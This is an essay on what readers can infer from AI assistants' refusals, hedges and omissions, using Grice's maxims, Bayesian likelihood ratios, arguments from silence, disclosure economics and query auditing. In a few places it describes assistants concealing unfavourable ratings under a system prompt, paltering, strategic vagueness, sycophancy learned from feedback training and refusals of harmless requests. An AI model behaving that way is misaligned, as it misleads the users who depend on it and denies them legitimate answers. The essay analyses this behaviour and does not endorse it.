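# What refusals, hedges and omissions in AI outputs reveal

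## What a refusal, a hedge or an omission can tell a reader

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini often decline a request, qualify the reply, keep it vague, or leave something out without saying so. Readers regularly draw conclusions from these non-answers. They may conclude that the model lacks the information, that its operator has instructed it not to answer, or that the truth must embarrass somebody. Some of these conclusions are sound, but many are not. This kind of reasoning is older than AI, and one of its best-known successes comes from the history of the atomic bomb.

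In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov and his colleague Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. The American *Physical Review* published their letter that July (Flerov and Petrjak 1940, in the journal's spelling). After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, Flerov joined the armed forces but kept following the uranium literature whenever he could. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he noticed that articles on the subject no longer appeared in foreign publications, as they regularly had before the war. He concluded that the work had become a military secret and that other countries were building an atomic bomb. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

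Flyorov was right about the American project, but it is harder to establish what his letter achieved. William Ashworth writes in the Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026) that Stalin promptly set up a bomb programme in response. But according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, reviewing David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books in 1995, could not tell whether the letter would have made a difference by itself, because Soviet intelligence had meanwhile obtained the Maud Report, in which a British committee judged a bomb feasible.

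The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reconstructed why the papers had stopped. When the American government's uranium committee met in April 1940, an admiral who was present suggested that the physicists might censor themselves, and the government did nothing more. In June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists that described the first step towards making plutonium, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. That same month Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin began asking journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them, and within a few weeks his committee controlled what American journals published on the subject. Flerov was right about the project, but the silence he took for military classification had begun as a private arrangement among scientists in a country still at peace.

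### The kinds of non-answer

Suppose a bank employee asks the bank's AI assistant whether a client has ever missed a loan payment, and the client missed one in March. The assistant might say that it cannot discuss that client. This is a refusal, an output that openly declines all or part of a request. The assistant might instead say that the client has probably kept up with its payments, where "probably" is a hedge, a word or phrase that weakens the speaker's commitment to a claim. It might say that the client's record is much like that of other firms its size, which is too vague to answer the question. Or it might list only the payments that the client made on time. If the assistant had the March record and left it out without saying so, the reply contains an omission.

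Vagueness often comes from a lack of knowledge, but strategic vagueness instead serves the speaker's purpose. The list of punctual payments may also be paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements.

Readers can see a refusal, but they can notice an omission only if they already know from another source that there was more to say. So, somewhat perversely, the employee is likely to be suspicious of the assistant that openly declined and satisfied with the one that left out March.

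### Why a model may not answer

The same words on the screen can have quite different causes.

- The model does not have the information. The event may be more recent than its training data, or the bank may never have connected it to the loan records.
- The developer trained it to avoid the topic. Such training works from examples, and a model can end up declining harmless requests that merely resemble the ones its developer had in mind.
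- A separate filter blocked the text. Many assistants pass the user's request, or the model's draft, through a second program that looks for forbidden content. The user then sees a stock message, even if the model had a good answer ready.
- A hidden instruction forbids it. A company that deploys a model usually writes a system prompt, a text that the model receives before the conversation starts and that the user normally does not see.
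- The model treated the point as irrelevant, or left it out to keep the reply short.
- The model is concealing something. It has the information, the question calls for it, and the model withholds it so that the user will not find out.

These can overlap, since a hidden instruction may lead a model to conceal something. El Touny (2026), in *Silenced by Design*, uses a coarser division, condensed from von Recum and colleagues' 2024 taxonomy of 16 categories of refusal. "Should not" refusals follow from policy, such as the developer's system prompt, the law or someone's privacy. "Cannot" refusals follow from the model's limits: a missing skill or tool, missing information, or a request that makes no sense. El Touny also describes the two usual stages of training behind refusals. In instruction fine-tuning, the model learns from sample prompts paired with ideal responses. In reinforcement learning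 from human feedback, people or other models rank pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the model shifts towards the kind ranked higher.

The causes are difficult to tell apart from outside. Microsoft's Copilot declined El Touny's request to summarise two published pieces on the use of AI in the Gaza war, citing "blocked content", and declined again when El Touny repeated the request later. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all complied. The second refusal makes a passing glitch unlikely, and the other assistants' summaries show that systems of this kind can do the task, but neither fact identifies the cause. Copilot's message revealed little, and El Touny files the refusal under three headings at once: a block by the developer, potentially harmful information, and content unsuitable for a workplace.

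Rephrasing a refused question can sometimes narrow down the reason for the refusal. One user told El Touny that ChatGPT had refused, on safety grounds, to explain a technical control in the US government's AI Action Plan, but answered when the user rephrased the question. Something in the first wording probably triggered the refusal, since neither ignorance nor a strict ban on the subject easily explains why ChatGPT answered the second time.

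### Why people read meaning into a shortfall

In his essay *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners in ordinary conversation assume a speaker is cooperating with them. He spelled out that assumption as a set of maxims: speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires and no more, say only what they believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. When a reply falls short of these maxims, the listener looks for an explanation that still makes sense of the speaker's behaviour, and takes that explanation as part of what the speaker conveyed.

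In one of Grice's examples, someone planning a holiday in France asks where a friend lives and is told, "Somewhere in the South of France." The person answering can tell that a town would be more useful, but naming one without evidence would break the maxim about truthfulness. The listener therefore concludes that the person answering doesn't know which town.

In another example, a professor writes a reference for a pupil who has applied for a job in philosophy, and praises only the pupil's English and regular attendance. Ignorance doesn't explain the omission here, because the professor taught the pupil and knows what a reference is for. The reader is left to conclude that the professor thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy but finds that too unkind to write down.

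Grice also allowed for refusals and omissions. A speaker can opt out openly, by saying that their lips are sealed, or break a maxim quietly, in which case they are liable to mislead.

The inference from the reference letter works only if the professor knew the pupil, understood what the reader wanted, and chose the words with that reader in mind. With a language model, any of these conditions can fail. The model may never have had the information. A filter that blocks a reply may be matching patterns in the text without estimating what the user needs. The developer's staff, the people who ranked sample responses and the company that wrote the system prompt all shaped the wording, and perhaps none of them thought about this question. The user cannot see the instructions, and so does not know what would have counted as a full answer. A stock refusal is closer to a letter from a college office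 that sends the same two lines about every pupil, from which a reader can infer nothing about how good one pupil is at philosophy.

Grice's maxims are still useful for interpreting a language model's replies. Models learn from human writing, most of which follows the maxims, so a reply that gives less information than expected can mean what it would mean from a person. The reader needs a way to decide how much weight to give the shortfall in each case.

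### The likelihood ratio

The weight depends on a comparison. How probable is the non-answer if the reader's suspicion is true, and how probable is it if the suspicion is false? The first number divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule in its odds form gives the change in belief:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

Here H is the hypothesis, E is the observation, and P(E | H) is the probability of E if H is true. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.2 means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

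In the bank example, before asking anything, the employee thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant has a hidden instruction about this client. If the instruction exists, the assistant refuses her question 90% of the time. If it doesn't, the assistant still refuses 30% of the time, because questions about loans tend to trigger its general caution. When the assistant refuses, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.75 and the probability rises to 0.75/1.75, or about 43%.

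Counting cases gives the same result. Of 1,000 such assistants, 200 have the instruction and 180 of those refuse. The other 800 don't have it, and 240 of them refuse. So 180 of the 420 refusals come from assistants with the instruction. The employee should take her suspicion much more seriously than before, but it is still more likely wrong than right. Starting from 0.2, she would need a ratio above 4 to bring the probability above 0.5. An answer would have lowered the probability to about 0.03, because only 20 of the 580 assistants that answer have the instruction.

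If the assistant instead refuses 90% of the time whether or not the instruction exists, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability that the instruction exists stays at 0.2. A refusal with the same wording then provides no evidence about the instruction.

People tend to neglect the refusal rate when there is nothing to hide. The employee can estimate it roughly by asking the same question about other, similar clients. Asking again about the same client helps much less. If she applied the ratio of 3 once for each of three refusals, she would arrive at a probability of 0.87. That would be valid only if the refusals were independent given the hypothesis, and a filter or trained habit that produced the first will probably produce the other two.

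It also matters whether she is testing for a hidden instruction about the client or for a missed payment in March. The refusal is evidence that the client missed the payment only if the assistant would have been less likely to refuse had the client paid on time.

Flerov's case looks more mixed in this light. Weart found that after war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany withheld papers on fission and on anything else of even remote military interest. They would have done so with or without a bomb project, so the missing papers were weak evidence of one. Peierls recounts in The New York Review of Books that Soviet nuclear research had stopped in 1941 because most physicists had moved to other war work. A foreign reader who inferred a secret Soviet bomb project from missing Soviet papers that year would have been wrong.

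American journals were a better source. They kept printing fission research well into 1940, while the United States was neutral, so an abrupt stop was hard to explain innocently. Historians call an inference from what a source doesn't mention an argument from silence, and it works only if the source would normally have covered the matter. The wartime evidence became less clear, though. *Time* reported that two national scientific bodies had announced voluntary censorship of all American scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one. Under a general policy like that, missing papers on any one subject are less of a clue.

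### Revealing too much, and misleading

Flerov learned from the American physicists' silence that they had a secret, which was more than the censors intended, but the silence still protected much of its content. The physicists withheld, for example, a measurement by Herbert Anderson and Enrico Fermi showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and could therefore serve in a reactor. German scientists made their own measurements later in 1940, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many, and turned to deuterium, which they never managed to get enough of. Publishing the American figure could have corrected their mistake, and Weart thinks it might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

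An AI assistant's non-answer can give away information or create a false belief, and these are separate problems. If a bank's assistant talks freely about every client but one, its refusal to discuss that client reveals too much. If an employee takes a filter's stock message as a sign of scandal, or takes a list of punctual payments as a client's full payment record, she has been misled, even if nobody intended it. Fixing one problem can make the other worse. If the assistant refused questions about all clients, no single refusal would stand out, but employees who hadn't heard of the policy would have many more refusals to misread.

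The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), used the term "information hazard" for a risk of harm from the spread, or possible spread, of true information. The fact that someone is withholding an answer can be hazardous too, as it was for the Americans when Flerov noticed that their papers had stopped appearing.

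## When silence and vagueness count as evidence

People often draw conclusions from what a source leaves out, even when it has no reason to hide anything. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, borrow an example from the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton. A passenger wants to know whether the 13:00 train from London King's Cross to Newcastle stops at Hatfield. The timetable doesn't list Hatfield, so she concludes that the train doesn't stop there. Her conclusion is reasonable because whoever compiled the timetable meant to list every stop. If a travel blog about the same journey didn't mention Hatfield, that would be almost no evidence that the train doesn't stop there.

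A reply from an AI model can be more like the timetable or more like the blog. Suppose a man asks an assistant how much of a herbal supplement to take with his blood-pressure tablets. The assistant describes what the supplement is for, gives the usual dose and mentions no problem with combining the two. He would like to conclude that there is no problem. Assume for now that nobody involved in the reply wanted to hide anything from him.

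### "I would have heard about it by now"

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has examined this kind of reasoning in several works, including *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (Goldberg, 2011). *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others* (Gerken, 2012) quotes a description from his earlier book, in which a person wonders whether a claim is true and comes to believe it is false because they would have heard the news by now. People reason this way, usually without noticing, when they assume there was no earthquake in their own capital today because they have heard nothing about one.

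Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, credit Goldberg with the first systematic account of when such reasoning is good. He requires five things:

- There is a source that the person relies on for matters of this kind.
- The source covers those matters reliably, so that it would find out and report.
- Enough time has passed for it to have done so.
- The source has in fact stayed silent.
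- The person would have noticed a report if there had been one.

Goldberg thinks the five conditions together are enough for knowledge, provided the belief is also true. He is a reliabilist, meaning he judges a belief by how reliably the process behind it leads to truths. So the conditions must actually hold, whether or not the person has checked them. A newspaper reader has usually had years to learn what the paper would have printed. Few people have that much experience with a particular language model, and its developer may replace it within months.

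Goldberg writes about sources that investigate and report, which fits newspapers and neighbours. Pedersen and Kallestrup wanted the account to cover eyesight too, so they describe a source as something that tracks whether a claim is true and makes evidence about it available. Their wording also fits language models better, since a model answering from its training hasn't investigated anything. They count a source's coverage as good if, for a high proportion of claims, relying on the source gives a person evidence for the claim if and only if the claim is true. They show that when coverage is good in this sense, lacking adequate evidence for a claim is itself adequate evidence against it.

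They also accept the philosopher Axel Gelfert's requirement that the evidence must spread beyond whoever first has it. A national news agency may depend on a global one, which depends on a reporter in the field. The chain behind a model's reply is longer. Somebody must have studied the supplement together with the tablets and published the result, the training data must have included the text, the model must have learned it, and the reply must mention it. If any of these steps fails, the result is the same silence.

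### How strong the inference is

Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* traces the familiar slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" to an argument among Victorian geologists about how foreign rocks had come to lie in England. Henry Howorth proposed that Danish pirates had used some of them as anchors. If a glacier had carried them, he asked, where was the ridge of debris that a glacier leaves at its front? Thomas Sheppard replied in 1895 with the slogan, which he credited to a fellow geologist, Dugald Bell. But Bell didn't treat it as a rule without exceptions. In another such dispute two years later, he argued that the sea had never covered the land, because it would have left traces in innumerable places and hardly anyone had found any.

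Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, explained why some arguments of the form "nobody has shown otherwise" persuade and others don't. They argued that arguments with this structure can be reasonable, and that the examples in logic textbooks, which traditionally class the form as a fallacy, are merely weak. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" is a very weak argument, but "this drug is safe, because no one has found any side effects" may be quite good if people have looked properly.

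What counts as looking properly depends on two properties of the test. Its sensitivity, n, is the probability that it finds a toxic effect if the drug is toxic. Its selectivity, l, is the probability that it finds nothing if the drug is harmless. If h is the prior probability that the drug is toxic, then

P(harmless | nothing found) = l(1 − h) / [l(1 − h) + (1 − n)h]

When the prior h is one half and a test is better than chance, a positive finding is more convincing than a negative one if the test's selectivity is higher than its sensitivity. Oaksford and Hahn argue that many clinical and psychological tests have higher selectivity than sensitivity, which would explain why arguments from silence tend to feel weaker than arguments from positive findings.

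The completeness of a source also comes in degrees. Hahn and her colleagues imagine the organiser of a staff picnic who reports that Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming". This is no reason to expect Smith if nobody has replied yet, but it establishes that he is coming if everybody has. In between, confidence should rise with the number of replies. Walton calls this kind of completeness epistemic closure, and *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure* (Hundleby, 2021) treats Goldberg's coverage as a special case of it.

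Historians need a version for authors who are long dead. Milstead (2018), in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, applies a method from the philosopher Timothy McGrew that uses three probabilities: that the author noticed the event if it happened, that he wrote it down if he noticed it, and that the record reached us if he wrote it down. Multiplying them gives roughly the chance that we would have heard of the event if it happened. Suppose that the event was as likely as not to begin with. If each probability is 0.9, the product is about 0.73, and the author's silence raises the probability that nothing happened from 0.5 to 0.79. If each is 0.67, the product falls to 0.3 and the silence raises that probability only to about 0.59, so silence can be weak evidence even when each step is fairly likely.

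Milstead's own case comes from 1874, when Walter Cassels argued that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the Gospels of Luke and John because the later historian Eusebius never mentions Papias referring to them. The theologian J. B. Lightfoot complained that Cassels was inferring Papias's ignorance from Eusebius's silence. The inference has six links, because Eusebius would have had to notice, record and hand down what Papias had noticed, recorded and handed down. If each link has a probability of 0.95, the silence is about as strong evidence as with three links at 0.9, but at 0.6 it is hardly evidence at all. Anyone who concludes from a model's summary of a long report that the inspectors behind the report found no problems is making the same kind of inference.

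Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, examined fossils. If two species share an ancestor, intermediate creatures probably once existed, so failing to find their fossils is some evidence against the shared ancestor. Wallach (2019), in *Inference from absence*, adapts Sober's model to archaeology, where the hypothesis is that people once lived on a site. He assumes at first that they would certainly have left traces. Let α be the chance that a search finds a trace if one is there, and q the chance that a site where nobody lived contains a stray trace. The likelihood ratio in favour of "nobody lived here", after a search that found nothing, is then

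(1 − αq) / (1 − α)

The ratio is 1.1 when both numbers are 0.1, as in a search for rare fossils, and 4.6 when only α is raised to 0.8, as in a careful excavation. Sober concluded that the slogan is false but often harmless, because gaps like the fossil one provide so little evidence. Wallach concluded that archaeologists are right to take gaps seriously, since settled people leave rubbish everywhere and much of it lasts.

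Michael Strevens objected to Sober that the probabilities in a case like the fossils depend on background assumptions about which scientists may differ, so the inference isn't very objective. Wallach thinks this objection mostly doesn't apply to a systematic excavation, because archaeologists agree that a settlement leaves plenty behind. It does apply to language models, because few people outside a model's developer know what its training data contained, and how often it gives an unprompted warning can change with the next version.

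### The missing objection, condition by condition

The man with the supplement can learn something from the model's silence only if some source covers his question. If no one has studied the supplement with his tablets, the model has no warning to repeat, however dangerous the combination may be. Its silence is then equally likely whether the combination is safe or dangerous, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and he has learned nothing about his risk. A fluent paragraph about a well-known herb can hide this, because there may be thousands of pages about the herb and none about the combination.

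Reliable coverage is harder to judge, and it depends on how long the reply can be. In a 150-word answer, the model will mention a few points and omit the rest, so a missing minor interaction suggests, at most, that the model ranked other points above it. If the man had asked for the three main risks, he could have learned nothing from the absence of a fourth.

The wording of his question matters even more. He asked about the dose, so a reply that covers only the dose is cooperative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when someone asks about the dose, the model mentions a serious objection to the combination 30% of the time if there is one, and raises a false alarm 2% of the time if there isn't. Silence then raises the probability that the combination is harmless only from 50% to 58%. If he instead asked for every reason not to combine the two, the model might mention a real objection 95%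 of the time, but it might also give a spurious one 60% of the time when no real one exists, because the question invites objections. Silence would then raise the probability from 50% to 89%.

The reverse is true of an objection. If the model volunteers one when he asks about the dose, the probability that it is real is 94%, but if he has asked for objections, the probability is only 61%. So asking for objections is the better way to seek reassurance, but a warning deserves the most weight when nobody requested it. The worst wording is "Why is this supplement a good idea with my tablets?", because it invites the model to leave out what he needs to know.

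Goldberg's condition about time makes the model's training cut-off, the date when its training data end, relevant. If a regulator issued a warning last month and the cut-off was last year, the model's silence is no evidence about whether the warning exists. Silence is also weaker evidence about findings from the months just before the cut-off, because people write about a finding for years and the training data include only the earliest of that writing. A web search can make up for the missing data, but only if the assistant runs one and it finds the warning.

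It is harder to tell whether a model has stayed silent than whether a newspaper has. A model usually writes its reply by drawing each successive piece of text at random from a range of likely continuations, so the same question can produce an objection in one reply and none in the next. McGrew's method helps here. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the model has learned of the objection, if it exists, and that a model that has learned of it mentions it in 40% of its replies. The chance that a given reply mentions the objection, if it exists, is then 30%, as before. Ignoring false alarms, one silent reply has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.7, or about 1.4, in favour of there being no objection.

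If the man asks five times in separate conversations and never gets an objection, the ratio rises to about 3.2. Treating the replies as independent would give almost 6, which is too high because they all come from one model that may never have learned the fact. However often he asks, the ratio can't go above 1/0.25, or 4. Asking again makes it less likely that the model left out an objection by chance, but he needs a different source in case the model never learned the fact.

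He also has to notice an objection if there is one. Klieber (2024), in *Conversational silence reconsidered*, distinguishes a person who says nothing from one who talks but stays silent on a particular matter, and thinks the two need different treatment. The man has met the second kind of silence, and the three helpful paragraphs he received make it easy to overlook the missing fourth. He may also make the opposite mistake, and think an objection is missing when he has skimmed past it in a subordinate clause with a Latin name in it.

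He can roughly gauge the model's coverage by asking it the same sort of question about combinations that pharmacists know to be dangerous. If it mentions the danger unprompted in nine cases out of ten, its silence about his own combination is some evidence of safety. This works less well if the test cases are famous, because the training data will have covered them far more thoroughly than his.

Silence may be useful even when it is weak evidence. Brewer discusses geologists who argue that plate tectonics began late because certain rocks are missing from older strata, even though very old rocks often don't survive. He defends the practice because it makes researchers investigate why the rocks are missing. They may never have formed, for instance, or erosion may have destroyed them. Similarly, a missing objection is a reason to ask the model what a pharmacist would worry about.

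*There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* goes further, arguing that some arguments from ignorance are cogent even when the truth might not have come to light. Irving Copi's 1953 logic textbook rejected such arguments except in law courts, where a person is presumed innocent until proven guilty. But a court may acquit without believing that the defendant is innocent. The man needs to judge whether his tablets are safe, and a rule about the burden of proof gives him no evidence of that.

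### When the sender wants to look good

An omission can count for more when the writer has a motive for it, as in Grice's reference letter, where the professor praised only the pupil's English and attendance. Hahn returned to this effect, known as damning with faint praise, in a later paper. In a simple Bayesian model, even weak praise can only raise the reader's opinion. If the model also includes the reader's expectation that the writer would have mentioned anything better, weak praise can lower it.

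*The Epistemic Weight of Silence* traces many such inferences to a conflict between what a source would like people to believe and its need to be accurate. If the source stays silent on the point, it is probably because it doesn't believe what it would have liked to say.

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out the extreme case in separate papers on sellers who know more than their buyers. Suppose a shop's AI assistant answers questions about the shop's dishwashers. An independent laboratory has rated each machine's reliability from 1 to 5, and all five ratings are equally common. The assistant can either show the customer the laboratory's certificate, which costs nothing, or leave reliability out, but it can't forge a certificate. The customer knows the shop has the certificate and will pay in proportion to the rating she expects.

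If the assistant never showed a certificate, the customer would expect the average rating, which is 3. But then the shop would do better to show the certificate whenever a machine is rated 5, which would lower the average rating of the machines whose certificates it doesn't show.

| Ratings still behind the silence | Rating the customer expects | Best machine in the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 5, so the shop discloses it |
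| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 4, so the shop discloses it |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3, so the shop discloses it |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2, so the shop discloses it |
| 1 | 1 | 1, and the shop gains nothing by disclosing it |

Economists call this unravelling. The best machine in any group with mixed ratings is better than the group's average, so the shop always has a reason to disclose that machine's rating. In the end the shop discloses every rating except the lowest, and a customer who sees no rating should assume it is a 1. The shop would rather not advertise a 2, but it does so because the customer would otherwise assume a 1.

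This is a strong conclusion to draw from silence, and it depends on all the assumptions. If certificates cost money to show, the shop may not show them for middling machines. If the customer doesn't know that ratings exist, she won't read anything into a missing one. She also has to be suspicious enough, and in laboratory tests of unravelling many buyers are too trusting. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* that people depart systematically from the rational updating in such models.

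### When the sender may not know

Unravelling also breaks down if the shop might have nothing to show. Ronald Dye analysed this possibility in 1985, with company managers who may or may not have received a piece of information. Suppose the laboratory has tested only half of the dishwashers so far. The assistant can prove a rating by showing the certificate, but it can't prove that no rating exists.

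The customer now has two explanations for silence. Half of all machines have no rating, and their average quality is 3. Each of the five ratings accounts for a tenth of all machines. If the shop hides the 1s and 2s, silence covers 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.7 of the machines, and their average quality is

(0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) / 0.7 = 1.8 / 0.7 ≈ 2.6

The shop does better to stay silent about a machine rated 2, because the customer then takes it for a 2.6, and to show the certificate of a machine rated 3. So it has no reason to change its policy, and no other policy is stable. If it hid only the 1s, customers would take a machine it was silent about for a 2.7, and it would want to hide the 2s as well. If it hid the 1s, 2s and 3s, customers would still assume only a 2.6, and it would want to show the 3s again.

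A bad rating is therefore easier to hide when a machine might have no rating at all. The customer values a machine with a hidden rating of 1 at 2.6, but if she knew that every machine had been rated, she would have known this one had the worst rating. She also values the machines that really have no rating at 2.6, although they are worth 3 on average, because she can't tell them from the ones with something wrong.

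The more plausible it is that the shop doesn't know a machine's rating, the better silence hides a bad one. If only 10% of machines had no rating, the shop would hide just the 1s, and the machines it stayed silent about would average 1.7. Once more than one in six machines have no rating, it begins to hide the 2s as well. If 90% had none, the average would be 2.9, only slightly below that of all machines. The shop never gains by hiding a 3, however many machines have no rating.

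The same figures can be expressed as likelihood ratios. With half of the machines unrated, silence is certain if the machine's true quality is 1 or 2 and has a probability of 0.5 otherwise, so the ratio is 2. Silence then raises the probability of a bad machine from 40% to 57%. With 90% unrated, the ratio falls to 1.1 and the customer can mostly ignore the silence.

Missing information is often a plausible explanation for a language model's silence, because everybody knows that models have gaps. If a general-purpose assistant doesn't mention a dishwasher's rating, it probably doesn't have it, so the customer should hardly lower her opinion of the machine. That explanation is less plausible for the shop's own assistant, which has access to the product records, and it is very implausible if that assistant quotes the ratings of eleven machines and leaves out the twelfth. Asking whether it has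 the rating may not help, since "I don't have that information" is still hard to check.

### Why an interested party is vague

Most of what an assistant writes comes without proof, such as a certificate, so the reader has to take it on trust. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied this situation in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and the receiver can't check.

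Suppose an insurer's assistant knows how much cover a customer needs, and every amount from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The customer wants to buy exactly what she needs, but the insurer wants her to buy 10 more. If she believed whatever figure the assistant gave, the insurer would want it to report 50 when she needed 40. She would learn to subtract 10, and the insurer would then want it to report 60, so no exact figure can keep its meaning.

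Two rough messages can be credible. Suppose the assistant recommends "modest" cover when a customer needs less than 30 and "substantial" cover when she needs more. Knowing this, she buys 15 in the first case and 65 in the second, the midpoints of the two ranges. If she needs exactly 30, the insurer would like to sell her 40, which is 25 away from both, so it doesn't care which message she gets. If she needs less, it prefers "modest", and if she needs more, it prefers "substantial". The insurer therefore has no reason to mislead her about which range she is in, although it would have reason to mislead her about an exact figure.

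Crawford and Sobel proved that whenever the two parties' interests differ in this way, the sender in any stable communication divides the possibilities into a limited number of ranges and reveals only which range contains the truth. The closer the interests, the finer the ranges can be. If the insurer wanted to sell only 5 too much, the assistant could use up to three distinct messages, and if it wanted to sell only 1 too much, up to seven. At 25 or more, the assistant could tell her nothing she had reason to believe.

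The ranges are also uneven, with "modest" covering 30 points of the scale and "substantial" covering 70, so the recommendation that goes against the insurer's interest is much more precise. Even this rough advice helps her, reducing her typical error (measured as the root mean square) from about 29 points without advice to about 18. The insurer would also do better on average if it could bind itself to report the exact figure, but once she trusted exact figures, it would again be tempted to inflate them.

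In strategic vagueness, the assistant has the exact figure but offers an adjective, because a wary customer wouldn't believe anything more precise. This looks the same as the vagueness of an adviser who doesn't know the figure. The theory doesn't fully explain vague words, because it treats them as ranges with sharp edges, and nobody knows exactly where "substantial" begins. It also allows for an outcome in which the customer ignores whatever the assistant writes, so the assistant writes nothing informative.

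### Whether a model has motives

These results assume that the sender has settled preferences and that the receiver knows them. A language model may not have settled preferences. If asked about the same dishwasher twice, it may mention the rating only once. If told to answer as a consumer campaigner, it may write about little except the rating. If nothing consistently pushes the model towards flattering descriptions, its silence has no connection with the rating, and the unravelling argument does not apply.

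One reply is that the arithmetic works as long as silence is more common when the news is bad, and training can bring that about even if the model has no desires. Cheng and colleagues built persuasion games from trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. In each game the prosecution does best if the court convicts, whether or not the defendant is guilty, while the court wants to get the verdict right. Small models that had trained on several kinds of decision-maker shifted beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than models that had trained only on decision-makers who followed Bayes' rule. The rules of the game gave the models a side to argue, and training made them more persuasive.

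The company that deploys the model can also supply the motive. If the dishwasher shop's system prompt tells the assistant not to bring up ratings below 3, the shop is the sender in Dye's sense, even if the model is erratic about everything else. The shop doesn't need to have planned the concealment, because a manager who tries several prompts and keeps the one that sells the most dishwashers may end up with an assistant that leaves out the same ratings.

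The reply is sound, but it defends only part of the theory. Unravelling happens because senders with good news speak up. If the developer has trained the model to avoid all product ratings for fear of lawsuits, the model will leave out the 5s as well as the 1s, and the likelihood ratio is 1 again. Unravelling also requires the interested party to know the facts and have some influence over the particular answer. A shop that wrote one cheerful system prompt for ten thousand products may never have looked at the rating in question.

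Training on human feedback adds a difficulty that doesn't arise with the economists' senders. People often prefer replies that agree with them, so a model trained on their rankings may lean towards whatever the user seems to hope for. The insurance customer knew that the advice would err on the high side, but the man with the blood-pressure tablets may have set the direction of the bias himself, by asking how much of the supplement to take as though he had already decided to take it. If he finds out that the company selling the supplement also runs the assistant, he will have a second reason to expect the same omission.

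## How a refusal can give away the secret it protects

Refusing openly is more honest than hoping customers won't notice a missing rating, as the shop in the dishwasher example does, but a refusal can still reveal a secret. If a hospital's system refuses to answer questions about patients' records only when an answer would expose somebody, a user who knows this can infer the answer from the refusal. Computer scientists found this problem in databases of personal records, and much of what they learned applies to AI models.

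### Three numbers that sum to 15

Suppose the hospital lets researchers ask for totals and averages but never for one patient's record. Harmless answers can still add up to a harmful one. Vitaly Shmatikov's lecture slides *Query Auditing* give an example with four values, w, x, y and z, each either 0 or 1. Say that 1 means the patient has a certain disease. A researcher asks for three totals and learns that

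x + y + w = 1, y + z = 1, x + z = 1

No single total reveals anyone's diagnosis, but the last two together show that x and y are equal. They can't both be 1, because the first total would then be at least 2. So x and y are 0, w and z are 1, and the researcher knows all four diagnoses. If the values could be any real numbers, the same totals would not determine any of the four.

The query auditing problem is how to prevent this while still answering as much as possible. A program called an auditor records earlier questions and answers. When a new question arrives, the auditor checks whether the answer, combined with the earlier ones, would let the user work out somebody's value. If so, it refuses, and otherwise it answers truthfully.

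Shmatikov borrows an example from the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim in which this sensible procedure fails. A database holds three real numbers. The user asks for their sum and learns that it is 15. She then asks for the largest number, and the auditor refuses to answer.

The average of the three values is 5, so the largest is at least 5. If the largest were 9, for example, the auditor could safely tell her, because she still wouldn't know which value was the 9. The answer exposes a record only if the largest is exactly 5, because then all three must be 5. The auditor refuses in that case and no other, so she can infer all three values from the refusal.

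In another of Nissim's examples, each value is between 0 and 100, and the auditor must not let the user narrow any value down to a range one unit wide. The user asks for the sum of the first two values, and the auditor refuses. It would refuse only if the sum were at most 1 or at least 199, so she learns that both values are between 0 and 1 or both are between 99 and 100. She then asks for the sum of the second and third values. The auditor ignores its own refusals when deciding whether to answer, so it tells her the sum is 50. The second value therefore can't be 99 or more, so the first two values must be between 0 and 1 and the third between 49 and 50.

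Krishnaram Kenthapadi noted in his 2006 Stanford doctoral thesis that earlier work had overlooked the problem. An attacker could have used some previously proposed auditors to compromise the privacy of a large fraction of the people in the data.

### Deciding without looking at the answer

*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005), whose journal version is titled *Denials leak information* (2013), proposed a remedy. The auditor decides whether to refuse using only the new question, the earlier questions and its answers to them. It refuses if a truthful reply would expose a record under any set of values that fits those answers, whatever the real values are. Such an auditor is "simulatable" because anyone with the same history could simulate its decisions.

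The user also has that history, so she could have predicted the refusal before asking and learns nothing about the data from it. The refusal's likelihood ratio is 1 for any two of the remaining sets of values. The answers are safe too, because the auditor answers only after checking that no possible answer would expose anybody.

In the example, the values could still be 5, 5 and 5 once the user knows the sum, so the auditor always refuses to name the largest. Suppose everybody knows that the values are non-negative whole numbers that sum to 15. There are 136 ways to fill the three places, and naming the largest is dangerous in only one of them, but the simulatable auditor refuses in all 136.

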